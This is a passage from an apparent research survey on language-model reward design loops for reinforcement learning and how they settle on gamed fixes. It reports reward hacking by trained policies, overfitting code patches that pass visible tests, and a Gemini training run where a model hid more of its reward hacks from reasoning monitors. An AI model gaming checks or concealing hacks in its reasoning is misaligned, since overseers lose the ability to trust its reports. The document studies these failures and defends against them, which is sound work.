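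The test needs a stored success, and a car that has always circled has none. It also cannot detect a loophole that no stored episode contains, and a reward that ranks the episodes correctly may still be too hard to learn from. The choice of failed episodes matters as well. During development, the BIRD researchers tried a weaker test that checked only whether an expert policy earned more reward than a random one. They dropped it because it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. The original racing reward would also pass this weaker test, because a car that drives at random soon crashes.

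CARD writes one reward per round, so in BIRD's comparison it used about a tenth as much training as the other systems. It scored lower, but by less than the difference in training would suggest. Outside one group of robot-arm tasks, there was no success signal for sorting the stored episodes, and the test accepted every reward.

### Watching what the policy does

A robot can reach the goal in a way its designer would reject, and the success rate and component values may not reveal it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid that was supposed to push a package to a target but threw it there when trained with a reward from Eureka.

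The RDA system uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package and placing both hands on it, and writes a reward with one component per subtask. After the policy is trained, the model uses recordings of it to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and gives a reason for each score. The system averages the scores to choose the best reward and summarizes the reasons into a list of recurring failures. The model then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

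In one round, the humanoid leaned on the box and pushed it with its torso. The language model gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the box. It identified two problems: hand contact was weak, and the reward for forward motion had outweighed the reward for contact. It then changed the code so that the humanoid earned the forward reward only while both hands touched the box.

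This diagnosis is more specific than any that Eureka's statistics could support. It also shows why a failed subtask does not always identify the faulty component. The robot failed at the hand subtask because another component rewarded moving the box by any means. The model identified this by reasoning about the video and the code together. However, it also changed the hand component in the same revision, and no one trained a policy with only one of the two changes, so it is unclear whether both were necessary.

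Lee and colleagues tested RDA and Eureka with the same language model, GPT-5, and the same amount of training. GPT-4.1 rated how well videos of the final policies matched the instructions. On four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although RDA completed the tasks slightly less often. On 12 simpler robot-arm tasks, RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87.

They then added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks. Starting each policy from the previous round's best one raised the rating from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the visual analysis of the recordings accounted for most of the gain, raising the rating to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks raised it only to 0.84, though success rose from 0.83 to 1.0. But RDA selects rewards using a model's ratings of videos, and the policies were also evaluated that way, whereas Eureka selects by success rate. Part of the gap in ratings may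 therefore come from selection rather than diagnosis.

### Giving each component credit

In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate a score for each reward component, which they call a module. Their system keeps a pool of named modules and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. Between rounds, a language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module. If all the new versions do much worse than the best earlier result, the system restores the previous pool.

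A module's credit has two parts. One is the weight that the language model thinks it should have. The other measures how closely the module's reward followed the benchmark score during training:

$$c_k = w\,\max_\ell \operatorname{corr}_\ell(P, R_k) + (1-w)\,\max_\ell \operatorname{corr}_\ell(\Delta P, \Delta R_k).$$

$P$ is the smoothed benchmark score during training, $R_k$ is the smoothed reward from module $k$, and $\Delta P$ and $\Delta R_k$ are their changes over a fixed interval. The lag $\ell$ lets the score respond later than the reward, and $w$ balances the two correlations. The system combines $c_k$ with the language model's assessment, adds a bonus for modules it has rarely tried, and puts the top modules into the next reward, weighted by their combined credits.

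Suppose the racing car first learns to finish and later learns to circle instead. As the share of finished races falls, the reward from G falls and the rewards from K and F rise. K and F would then correlate negatively with the benchmark score and G positively, so the system would correctly move weight from the checkpoints and forward steps to the goal. But if the car circled from the start, the benchmark score would stay at zero and the correlations would be undefined, so the system would rely only on the language model's judgement.

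The correlation can also mislead, for the same reason that suspiciousness scores can. A robot that starts to walk uses more energy, so its penalty for effort grows as its benchmark score improves. The penalty would then appear to contribute little, even if it made the robot walk smoothly.

MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing system's on seven locomotion and control tasks, and 6.6% higher on ten tasks with two robot hands. It had the best result on four of the seven and two of the ten. When Liu and colleagues let the language model set the weights alone, results fell on all three tasks they tried. The largest fall was on a block-stacking task, from 0.313 (standard deviation 0.244 over five seeds) to 0.044. Per-module credit may well help, but three tasks with so much variation are weak evidence for it.

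### A checklist of faults and rules for spotting them

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats reward writing as debugging. Its researchers read rewards that the language model Claude Haiku had written for small grid puzzles and described three kinds of failure:

- Reward flooding, in which small payments at every step drown out the reward for finishing. The bonus of 0.02 per forward step, which taught an agent to walk in circles, is their example.
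- Misunderstanding the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions or reading a variable that does not exist.
- Shaping that is too weak to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from a failure of training.

The loop trains an agent with each reward function for 500 episodes and then applies three rules. The first two use the average reward per episode and the success rate.

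| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Progress has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, up by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The language model receives the code, the numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common failures, which includes an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. It revises the reward up to three times, stopping early if success reaches 95%. A new agent then trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

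The first rule would detect the circling car, which has 35 points and no finishes. But the warning applies to the whole reward, so the language model still has to find the responsible term by checking the code against the list of common failures.

In DoorKey-8×8, the puzzle with the key and the door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping, 58.3% with the language model's first attempt and 97.6% with the refined reward. In KeyCorridor, a harder puzzle, the figures were 11.7%, 31.2% and 86.7%. Each figure is an average over ten seeds. Refinement did not help in every puzzle. In one with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 54.4% with it, and in another no method reached 1%.

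In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. The agent succeeded 29% of the time. The language model removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for reaching new parts of the grid, and the success rate rose to 67%. After further revisions and full training, it reached 99%.

Removing the bonus was a sensible way to repair a real fault, but none of the three rules would have fired under the published thresholds. A success rate of 29% is too high for the first two, and a 500-episode run is too short for the third. The model presumably removed the bonus because the fixed list included an instruction to avoid such bonuses, or because it identified the problem on its own.

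### What the controls leave of that result

The researchers tested this possibility directly, by taking away parts of the feedback.

| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revisions with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions with numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method, with warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

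Success rate and average reward alone were of little use for revising the code. On KeyCorridor, the revised rewards did worse than the first attempts. Adding the fixed list, which is the same for every failure, recovered much of the difference. The warnings, the part of the method that depends on the particular failure, added 10 points in one puzzle and 16 in the other, but both gains could be due to chance.

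If the list is what matters, giving it to the language model at the start might work as well as refinement. To test this, the researchers gave the model the same list and a complete description of the environment for its first attempt. They then compared the resulting reward function with refined versions of it, using three language models.

| Language model | DoorKey-8×8, before and after refinement | KeyCorridor, before and after refinement |
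|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2%, 94.6% | 52.1%, 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1%, 99.9% | 84.2%, 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5%, 99.6% | 62.7%, 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With ten seeds each, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and five of the six averages rose. But a fuller description in the first prompt produced much of the improvement that had seemed to come from refinement. With that description, none of the models' rewards misused an action or a variable, so one of the three kinds of failure disappeared without any diagnosis.

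The warnings can also do harm. When the researchers switched off the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% over three seeds. They suspect that the rule had been raising false alarms early in training, which led the language model to spoil good rewards. That is plausible, but in the same experiment, switching off the rule for stalled progress lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could never fire in such short runs. This drop is larger than the rise they wanted to explain. Other reruns of the full method on KeyCorridor, with at most five seeds, averaged between 35% and 55%, so the headline figure of 86.7% may be higher than the method usually achieves.

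The rule was certain to raise false alarms on two simulated walking and running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was far above 0.5. The rule therefore fired after every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms. The researchers replaced the rule with one that checks for falling or flat returns, which ended the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with the repaired loop's rewards scored 472, while agents trained for longer on the simulator's own reward scored 882.

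### Bad rewards and unlucky training

A loop that revises rewards can only help if the reward is what makes the results vary. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* separates the two sources of variation. If $J$ is the trained agent's performance and $f$ the reward function that the language model happened to write, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[J] = \operatorname{Var}_f\big[\mathbb{E}[J \mid f]\big] + \mathbb{E}_f\big[\operatorname{Var}[J \mid f]\big].$$

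The first part is how much average performance differs between reward functions, and the second is how much performance differs between training runs on the same reward function. Both were estimated by training agents on each of five reward functions with the same five seeds, for a total of 25 runs per task.

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
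| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where the same reward works with some seeds but not others. The estimates are rough, and for Hopper the reward function's share could be anything from 0% to 63%.

The split is also useful outside these loops. On DoorKey, a single training run is quite informative about a reward, so a designer could do deletion tests with only a few seeds. On Hopper, if a designer deleted a term and the score changed, the change would probably be due to chance. A refinement loop that trains each reward once has the same problem, and its language model may then invent a reason for a chance difference.

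When rewards vary this much, generating several and keeping the best is a strong strategy in itself. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that the average generated reward fails, and they recommend running the whole search several times to find good ones.

### BIRD's comparison of systems and design choices

Each system's creators tested it with their own tasks, language model and training code, which makes the published results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* removes most of these differences by running Eureka, CARD, RDA, REvolve, R* and RF-Agent on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Every system except CARD had five rounds of eight rewards.

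REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards and combines members of the same group, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth. The researchers found no other consistent differences between the systems. Later rounds brought smaller gains than early ones. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

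They then took 30 design choices, from the published systems and their own ideas, and switched each one on separately in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped:

- grading each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
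- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

Statistics for each reward component, Eureka's main tool for diagnosis, are not on this list. They are the most direct attempt in any of these systems to identify which term is at fault. The researchers tested them in two forms, as feedback alone and as feedback combined with code that returns the components separately, and the appendix shows no clear benefit from either.

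The result does not necessarily contradict the 28.6% loss that Ma and colleagues measured. They used GPT-4 from early 2023, and the loss was greatest on complex robots. Six of BIRD's nine tasks used a single robot arm, and the other three were simple simulations. A stronger language model may also be able to infer from the code alone what GPT-4 could infer only with the statistics. The statistics may also help on some tasks and distract the model on others, which would leave no clear average effect.

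The researchers also improved the loop by trial and error. They started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four tasks, and kept five additions, none of which was a component statistic. The resulting system came second overall, ahead of all six published systems and behind only a version of itself that ranks rewards by the simulators' own rewards. But when two of the researchers watched the trained policies, some of the high-scoring ones moved in ways that neither would have accepted.

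### Finding the fault or finding a better reward

If feedback helped a language model locate faults, several rounds of revision should beat one large batch of first attempts. BIRD tested this with Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, comparing different ways of dividing the same total number of rewards into rounds. With 16 rewards, the division made little difference on seven tasks, but a single batch did worst on the other three, so feedback helped there. With 80 rewards, a single batch without feedback and ten rounds of eight each scored 0.01 higher on average than five rounds of 16.

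Ma and colleagues had found a larger benefit from feedback. Two rounds of 16 rewards beat a single batch of 32 on both their sets of tasks. The difference may again reflect the weaker language model and harder tasks.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes a similar comparison between a loop that includes diagnostic warnings and a simpler search without them. In the search, Claude Haiku wrote two rewards, and the system kept the better one and asked for two revisions based only on the numbers. With the same number of training episodes, the search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while the loop with warnings averaged 94.6% and 46.5%. Neither difference was significant, but the results give no sign that the diagnosis helped.

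BIRD also measured how the rewards changed, using a distance that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, the best reward of the first round was typically 0.2 to 0.3 from the simulator's own reward, which the task's designers wrote. Over five rounds, the average distance grew slightly for all four systems measured. It fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. The policies improved even though the rewards generally did not move towards the simulator's. That reward is an imperfect standard, since it may have faults and several different rewards can teach the same task.

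These results suggest that the loops improve rewards mostly by search. Most of them write many rewards and keep those that score well, and they benefit from the language model's prior knowledge of common mistakes. They do locate some faults, such as a per-step bonus that stands out in the code or a term that never changes, and RDA's account of the humanoid's torso is a real diagnosis. But Eureka, RDA and MLREF evaluate revisions by the new policies' scores, and the loop with warnings adopts each revision without comparing it with the previous one. None of them checks the diagnosis by changing only the suspected part and retraining with the same seeds.

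The loop records every version of the reward function and its score, so a designer can later test the changes separately to find out what was wrong. In the DoorKey run, success rose from 29% to 67% after the language model removed one bonus and added another. Two more reward functions, one with only the removal and one with only the addition, would show which change mattered. Each needs only 500 episodes of training, and on DoorKey a few seeds would probably be enough.

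## How a rewriting loop can settle on a gamed fix

A refinement loop keeps the reward that does best on its check, which may be a benchmark score, a model's rating of a video or a rule that looks for one bad behaviour. Training searches for a policy that scores well on the reward. The loop adds an outer search, for a reward whose policy scores well on the check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the outer search as

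$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the score that the check gives this policy. The intended objective affects the search only through $F$. The check is therefore a second objective, and a policy can satisfy it while failing the designer, just as the circling car satisfies its reward. A gamed fix is a reward change that passes the check in this way.

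A rewriting loop can settle on a gamed fix even if the language model does not write rewards to exploit the check, because the loop selects rewards that pass it. Suppose the loop tries 40 rewards, none of which repairs the fault, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing because of a weakness in the check. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. If one does, the loop will return it as its best result.

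A gamed fix can replace the unwanted behaviour with a different failure, hide the fault under test conditions, or remove the evidence the check relies on. Each of these needs a different safeguard.

### The symptom moves

In the racing example, a loop might check only for circling, rejecting any policy that passes the same checkpoint twice. Because the car drives for too long, the language model raises the time penalty T. The table shows the returns at four values of T, with an extra column for circling in 200-step episodes.

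| Time cost per step | Finishes | Circles, 100 steps | Circles, 200 steps | Crashes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (original) | 17 | 35 | 70 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 10 | 20 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −10 | −20 | −0.6 |
| 1.5 | −12 | −110 | −220 | −2.6 |

With a time penalty of 1.5 per step, the car stops circling and crashes as soon as it can. Crashing gives a total reward of −2.6, while finishing gives −12 because the time penalty over 20 steps exceeds all the rewards the car collects on the way. This reward function passes the check because a car that crashes after two steps never reaches the same checkpoint twice.

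A check for the intended outcome would reject the gamed fix. The share of races finished is zero under both the original reward and the new one, so a loop that selected by that share would record no improvement. The check needs to test for the behaviour the designer wants, because most of the many ways to avoid one particular failure are also failures.

Automatic warnings may not help here. The reward-hacking rule in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* would miss the crashing car because the car's reward is low. The warning about weak shaping would appear instead, and a language model that followed it might increase the checkpoint and forward bonuses, which caused the circling. The reward-hacking rule also raised false alarms on walking tasks, and the paper describes it as a heuristic that cannot prove reward hacking.

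### The fault is masked

With a time penalty of 0.3, the car finishes, so this reward would pass both the check for circling and a check that counts finished races. But the checkpoint and forward bonuses still total 0.4 per step, so a circling car gains 0.1 per step after the penalty. In episodes longer than 120 steps, circling again earns more than finishing, with 20 points compared to 12 at 200 steps.

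A time penalty of 0.5 per step is a better repair. It exceeds the 0.4 per step that circling earns from the bonuses, so circling loses points at any episode length. However, this depends on the course having a checkpoint every five steps. If there were one every two steps, 100 steps of circling would earn 20 points and finishing would earn 14. The designer could instead keep the original time penalty, delete the forward bonus and reward each checkpoint only on the first visit. Finishing would then earn 13 points, while circling would earn at most −1 in 100 steps and lose more the longer it lasted. Moving the checkpoints closer together would not make circling worthwhile.

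Changing the episode length can expose a masked fault, but only if the agent trains again. A policy that learned to finish in 100-step episodes will still finish in a simulator that allows 200 steps, because it ends the race after 20. Circling reappears only when a new agent trains with the longer limit. If retraining is impractical, the designer can write out the episodes and calculate their returns at several lengths, as in the table.

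People also accept rewards that work only where they tested them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

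When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had an optimal policy that did the task as well as possible, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty, 1 to an agent that was neither, and −0.05 to one that was both. This worked when the food was near the water. When they were nine steps apart, an agent that set out to eat had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, so the optimal policy was to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step. As in the racing reward, the bonus for an intermediate state was large enough to make reaching the goal unattractive.

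Most participants judged how good each state was in itself and gave it a matching reward. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over an episode. A language model could easily make the same mistake, and a loop with one fixed layout would not expose it.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward's success depended heavily on how the agent learned. They ranked 5,196 rewards for the same task by the true performance of agents trained on them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 rewards that the participants had written, correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

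This affected the participants' choices too. Of 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings, under which the final choice may have been better. It still shows how closely trial and error can fit a reward to one set-up. The evidence comes from a single small grid world, so the correlations may be higher elsewhere.

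A loop that trains every candidate with the same algorithm, discount factor and episode length is open to the same mistake. Before accepting a reward, the designer should train new agents on it with some of these settings changed. Training for longer also helps, because the corrected insulin reward in the previous experiments with human preferences did worse when training continued beyond the length used in the repair loop.

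Retraining with new seeds protects against accepting a reward that passed by luck. If a reward leads the car to finish with 60% of seeds, it has a 60% chance of passing a check based on one training run, but only an 8% chance of passing five out of five. When the time penalty is 0.3, finishing scores only two points more than circling, so results may well vary by seed.

### The evidence disappears

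A reward change can also hide the behaviour without stopping it. Suppose the check counts repeat visits to checkpoints, and the language model changes the reward to subtract a point for each repeat visit. The car can pass three checkpoints once each, then circle between two of them, where it still collects the forward bonus. Over 100 steps this earns 18 points, one more than finishing. The count of repeat visits falls to zero, but the car still never crosses the finish line.

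Google observed this effect in a language model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also penalized the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, which developers read for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

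A loop that judged this run by the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful for finding individual cases, but it had become misleading as a measure of progress.

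The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, though the two runs could have differed for other reasons.

A model's reasoning can become unreliable even when the model isn't penalized for mentioning a hack. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to hack their training tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. These models also learned to hack, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because the original model would have written such reasoning, so the penalty favoured keeping it while the answer changed.

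The safeguard is to keep at least one source of evidence out of both the reward and the loop's selection. Google cites its misapplied penalty as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and the comparison run is direct but limited evidence for that rule. A rewriting loop could easily break the rule, because a language model that reads transcripts full of admitted shortcuts may well add a penalty for admitting them. The designer should also measure the behaviour itself. Google found the rise in hacking by examining the solutions, and in the racing example the share of finished races would show that nothing had improved.

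### High scores that people reject

BIRD provides the best evidence of what happens when reward-writing systems optimize an imperfect check on robot tasks. Two of its researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without being told which system had produced each one. They scored how fully the robot completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was (how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done).

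The clearest failures came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. On these tasks, the systems that select by a numerical score use the simulator's own reward. Nine of the 67 learned policies scored above 75% on that reward, but the robots flailed their limbs as they moved. The raters judged all nine unnatural, giving them at most 2 out of 5.

To check whether the strange movements were an accident of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, and the other rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the learned policies, so a loop that selects by this reward cannot distinguish good walking from either behaviour.

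A more worrying example comes from Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm cares for a patient. A policy for scratching an itch scored well on the simulator's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents human preferences, so checking that reward too would have caught the problem.

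Watching the video would not necessarily have done so. The rank correlation between the raters' completion scores and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does simple jobs such as opening a drawer, but 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did because the arm appeared to be in the right place and the camera was too far away to show whether it was touching the patient. In HumanoidBench, they gave lower scores because they did not accept upright forward movement as walking.

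The study was small. Both raters had helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose, and only two tasks came from HumanoidBench. The raters agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). These limits matter for the correlations, and the one for Assistax could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. They matter much less for the scripted policies, because a single policy that gets a high score by hopping backwards is enough to show that the reward can be gamed.

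A vision-language model that judges policies from video has the same difficulty as a person, perhaps to a greater degree. On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. Some of the model's ratings may be more accurate than the benchmark, which rewards some bad policies. But if much of the disagreement is error, a loop that selects by these ratings will get worse at choosing between policies as they improve.

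The researchers recommend giving a judge the quantities that decide success, such as speed for a running task. The judge should also receive force measurements, since no camera angle shows how hard an arm is pressing. Their improved system gives the judge the robot's states as well as images, but they did not measure the effect of adding states separately. That system also failed to produce consistently successful and natural behaviour on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The evidence that video alone is inadequate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding measurements is sufficient.

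When a limit is known in advance, the designer can check it in code instead of relying on a judge. The simulator already calculates contact forces, so a few lines of code can reject any policy that exceeds a safe force. People should also look at what a judge is given. In BIRD, a model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result of the task, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves.

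### Tests the loop never sees

Software engineers have studied gamed fixes for longer, in programs that repair other programs. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) defines an overfitting patch as one that passes every available test, including the one that revealed the bug, but is still wrong. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and criticized earlier evaluations for grading repairs on the same tests that the repair programs had used to produce them.

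Newer repair methods also produce overfitting patches. SWE-bench is a standard collection of real bugs used to compare language models. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites research that found its published success rates were 6.2 percentage points too high on average because of these patches.

Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the effect of a refinement loop. For each of 449 bugs, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a visible test, while the benchmark's own tests stayed hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the visible test, but 50 of these (22%) failed the hidden tests.

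The remaining 220 cases went through a loop in which the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. It produced a passing pair in 22 cases, but 14 of those patches, or 64%, failed the hidden tests. In one case, the model called a text-replacement function three times to produce exactly the quotation marks that the test expected. The bugs that reached the loop were probably harder, which may account for part of the difference between 22% and 64%. Refinement led to a net gain of four correctly repaired bugs, but a designer who looked only at the visible tests would have counted 22. Both models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may overfit less often.

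Hiding the code of the visible test did not solve the problem. When the model's only feedback was that the test was still failing, the loop produced 14 patches that passed it, eight of which failed the hidden tests. Repeating that feedback was enough to guide the model towards patches that passed without being correct. In a reward loop, it is therefore not enough to keep the final check's code or formula out of the prompt. The check must also stay out of the selection process entirely.

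A second check can be very effective if its weaknesses are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier calculation, a loop with 40 useless rewards had an 87% chance of accepting one. If the designer then applies an independent check once, also with a 5% chance of passing a bad reward, the chance that a gamed fix passes both checks falls to about 4%. If the reward fails the second check and the designer sends it back to the loop, that check becomes part of the search, and the next candidate needs a new check.

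A hidden check doesn't protect against a gamed fix if it misses the same failures as the first check. For example, the reward with a time penalty of 0.3 would pass a second count of finished races in 100-step episodes, but it would fail a check that retrains the agent with 200-step episodes. The hidden check should therefore measure a different outcome or use different conditions.

A hidden check can also reject correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method of strengthening the tests for SWE-bench's 500 verified bugs. Of 100 examined patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones, 47 had faulty logic and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. However, the new tests for 53 of the 500 bugs initially required details specific to the reference solution, so they could have rejected correct patches. A hidden check for the racing car would have the same flaw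 if it required the car to follow one recorded path when the designer only wants it to finish the race.

### Confirming that the blamed term was the cause

A reward can pass every behavioural check even when the diagnosis behind it is false. This matters when the designer reuses the reward on another course or applies the same lesson to another task. In the racing example, the loop might report that the car circled because the time penalty was too small. The improvement at 0.3 seems to confirm this, and the diagnosis is true of that particular change under the counterfactual definition of blame.

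In the earlier table of deletion tests, removing K and F together stops the circling without any increase in the time penalty, while removing the time penalty alone does not. The repair should therefore target K and F, which the loop had left unchanged.

Training on the original reward and each of these two deletions with five seeds takes 15 runs. Most of the systems in BIRD's comparison trained 40 policies in a single search, so the confirmation would increase the number of training runs by less than half.

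The evidence for this safeguard comes from work outside automatic rewriting loops. For example, MacGlashan and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis of the bipedal walker by changing the suspected weight and retraining. Nobody appears to have measured how often a deletion test would expose a gamed fix in an automatic loop.

Testing whether a reward term caused the unwanted behaviour would not expose every gamed fix. In the pandemic simulation, the test would probably confirm that the public-health term caused the early lockdowns, even if the loop had "fixed" them by deleting that term. Catching such a fix would require a check on health or a person who looks at the infection figures.
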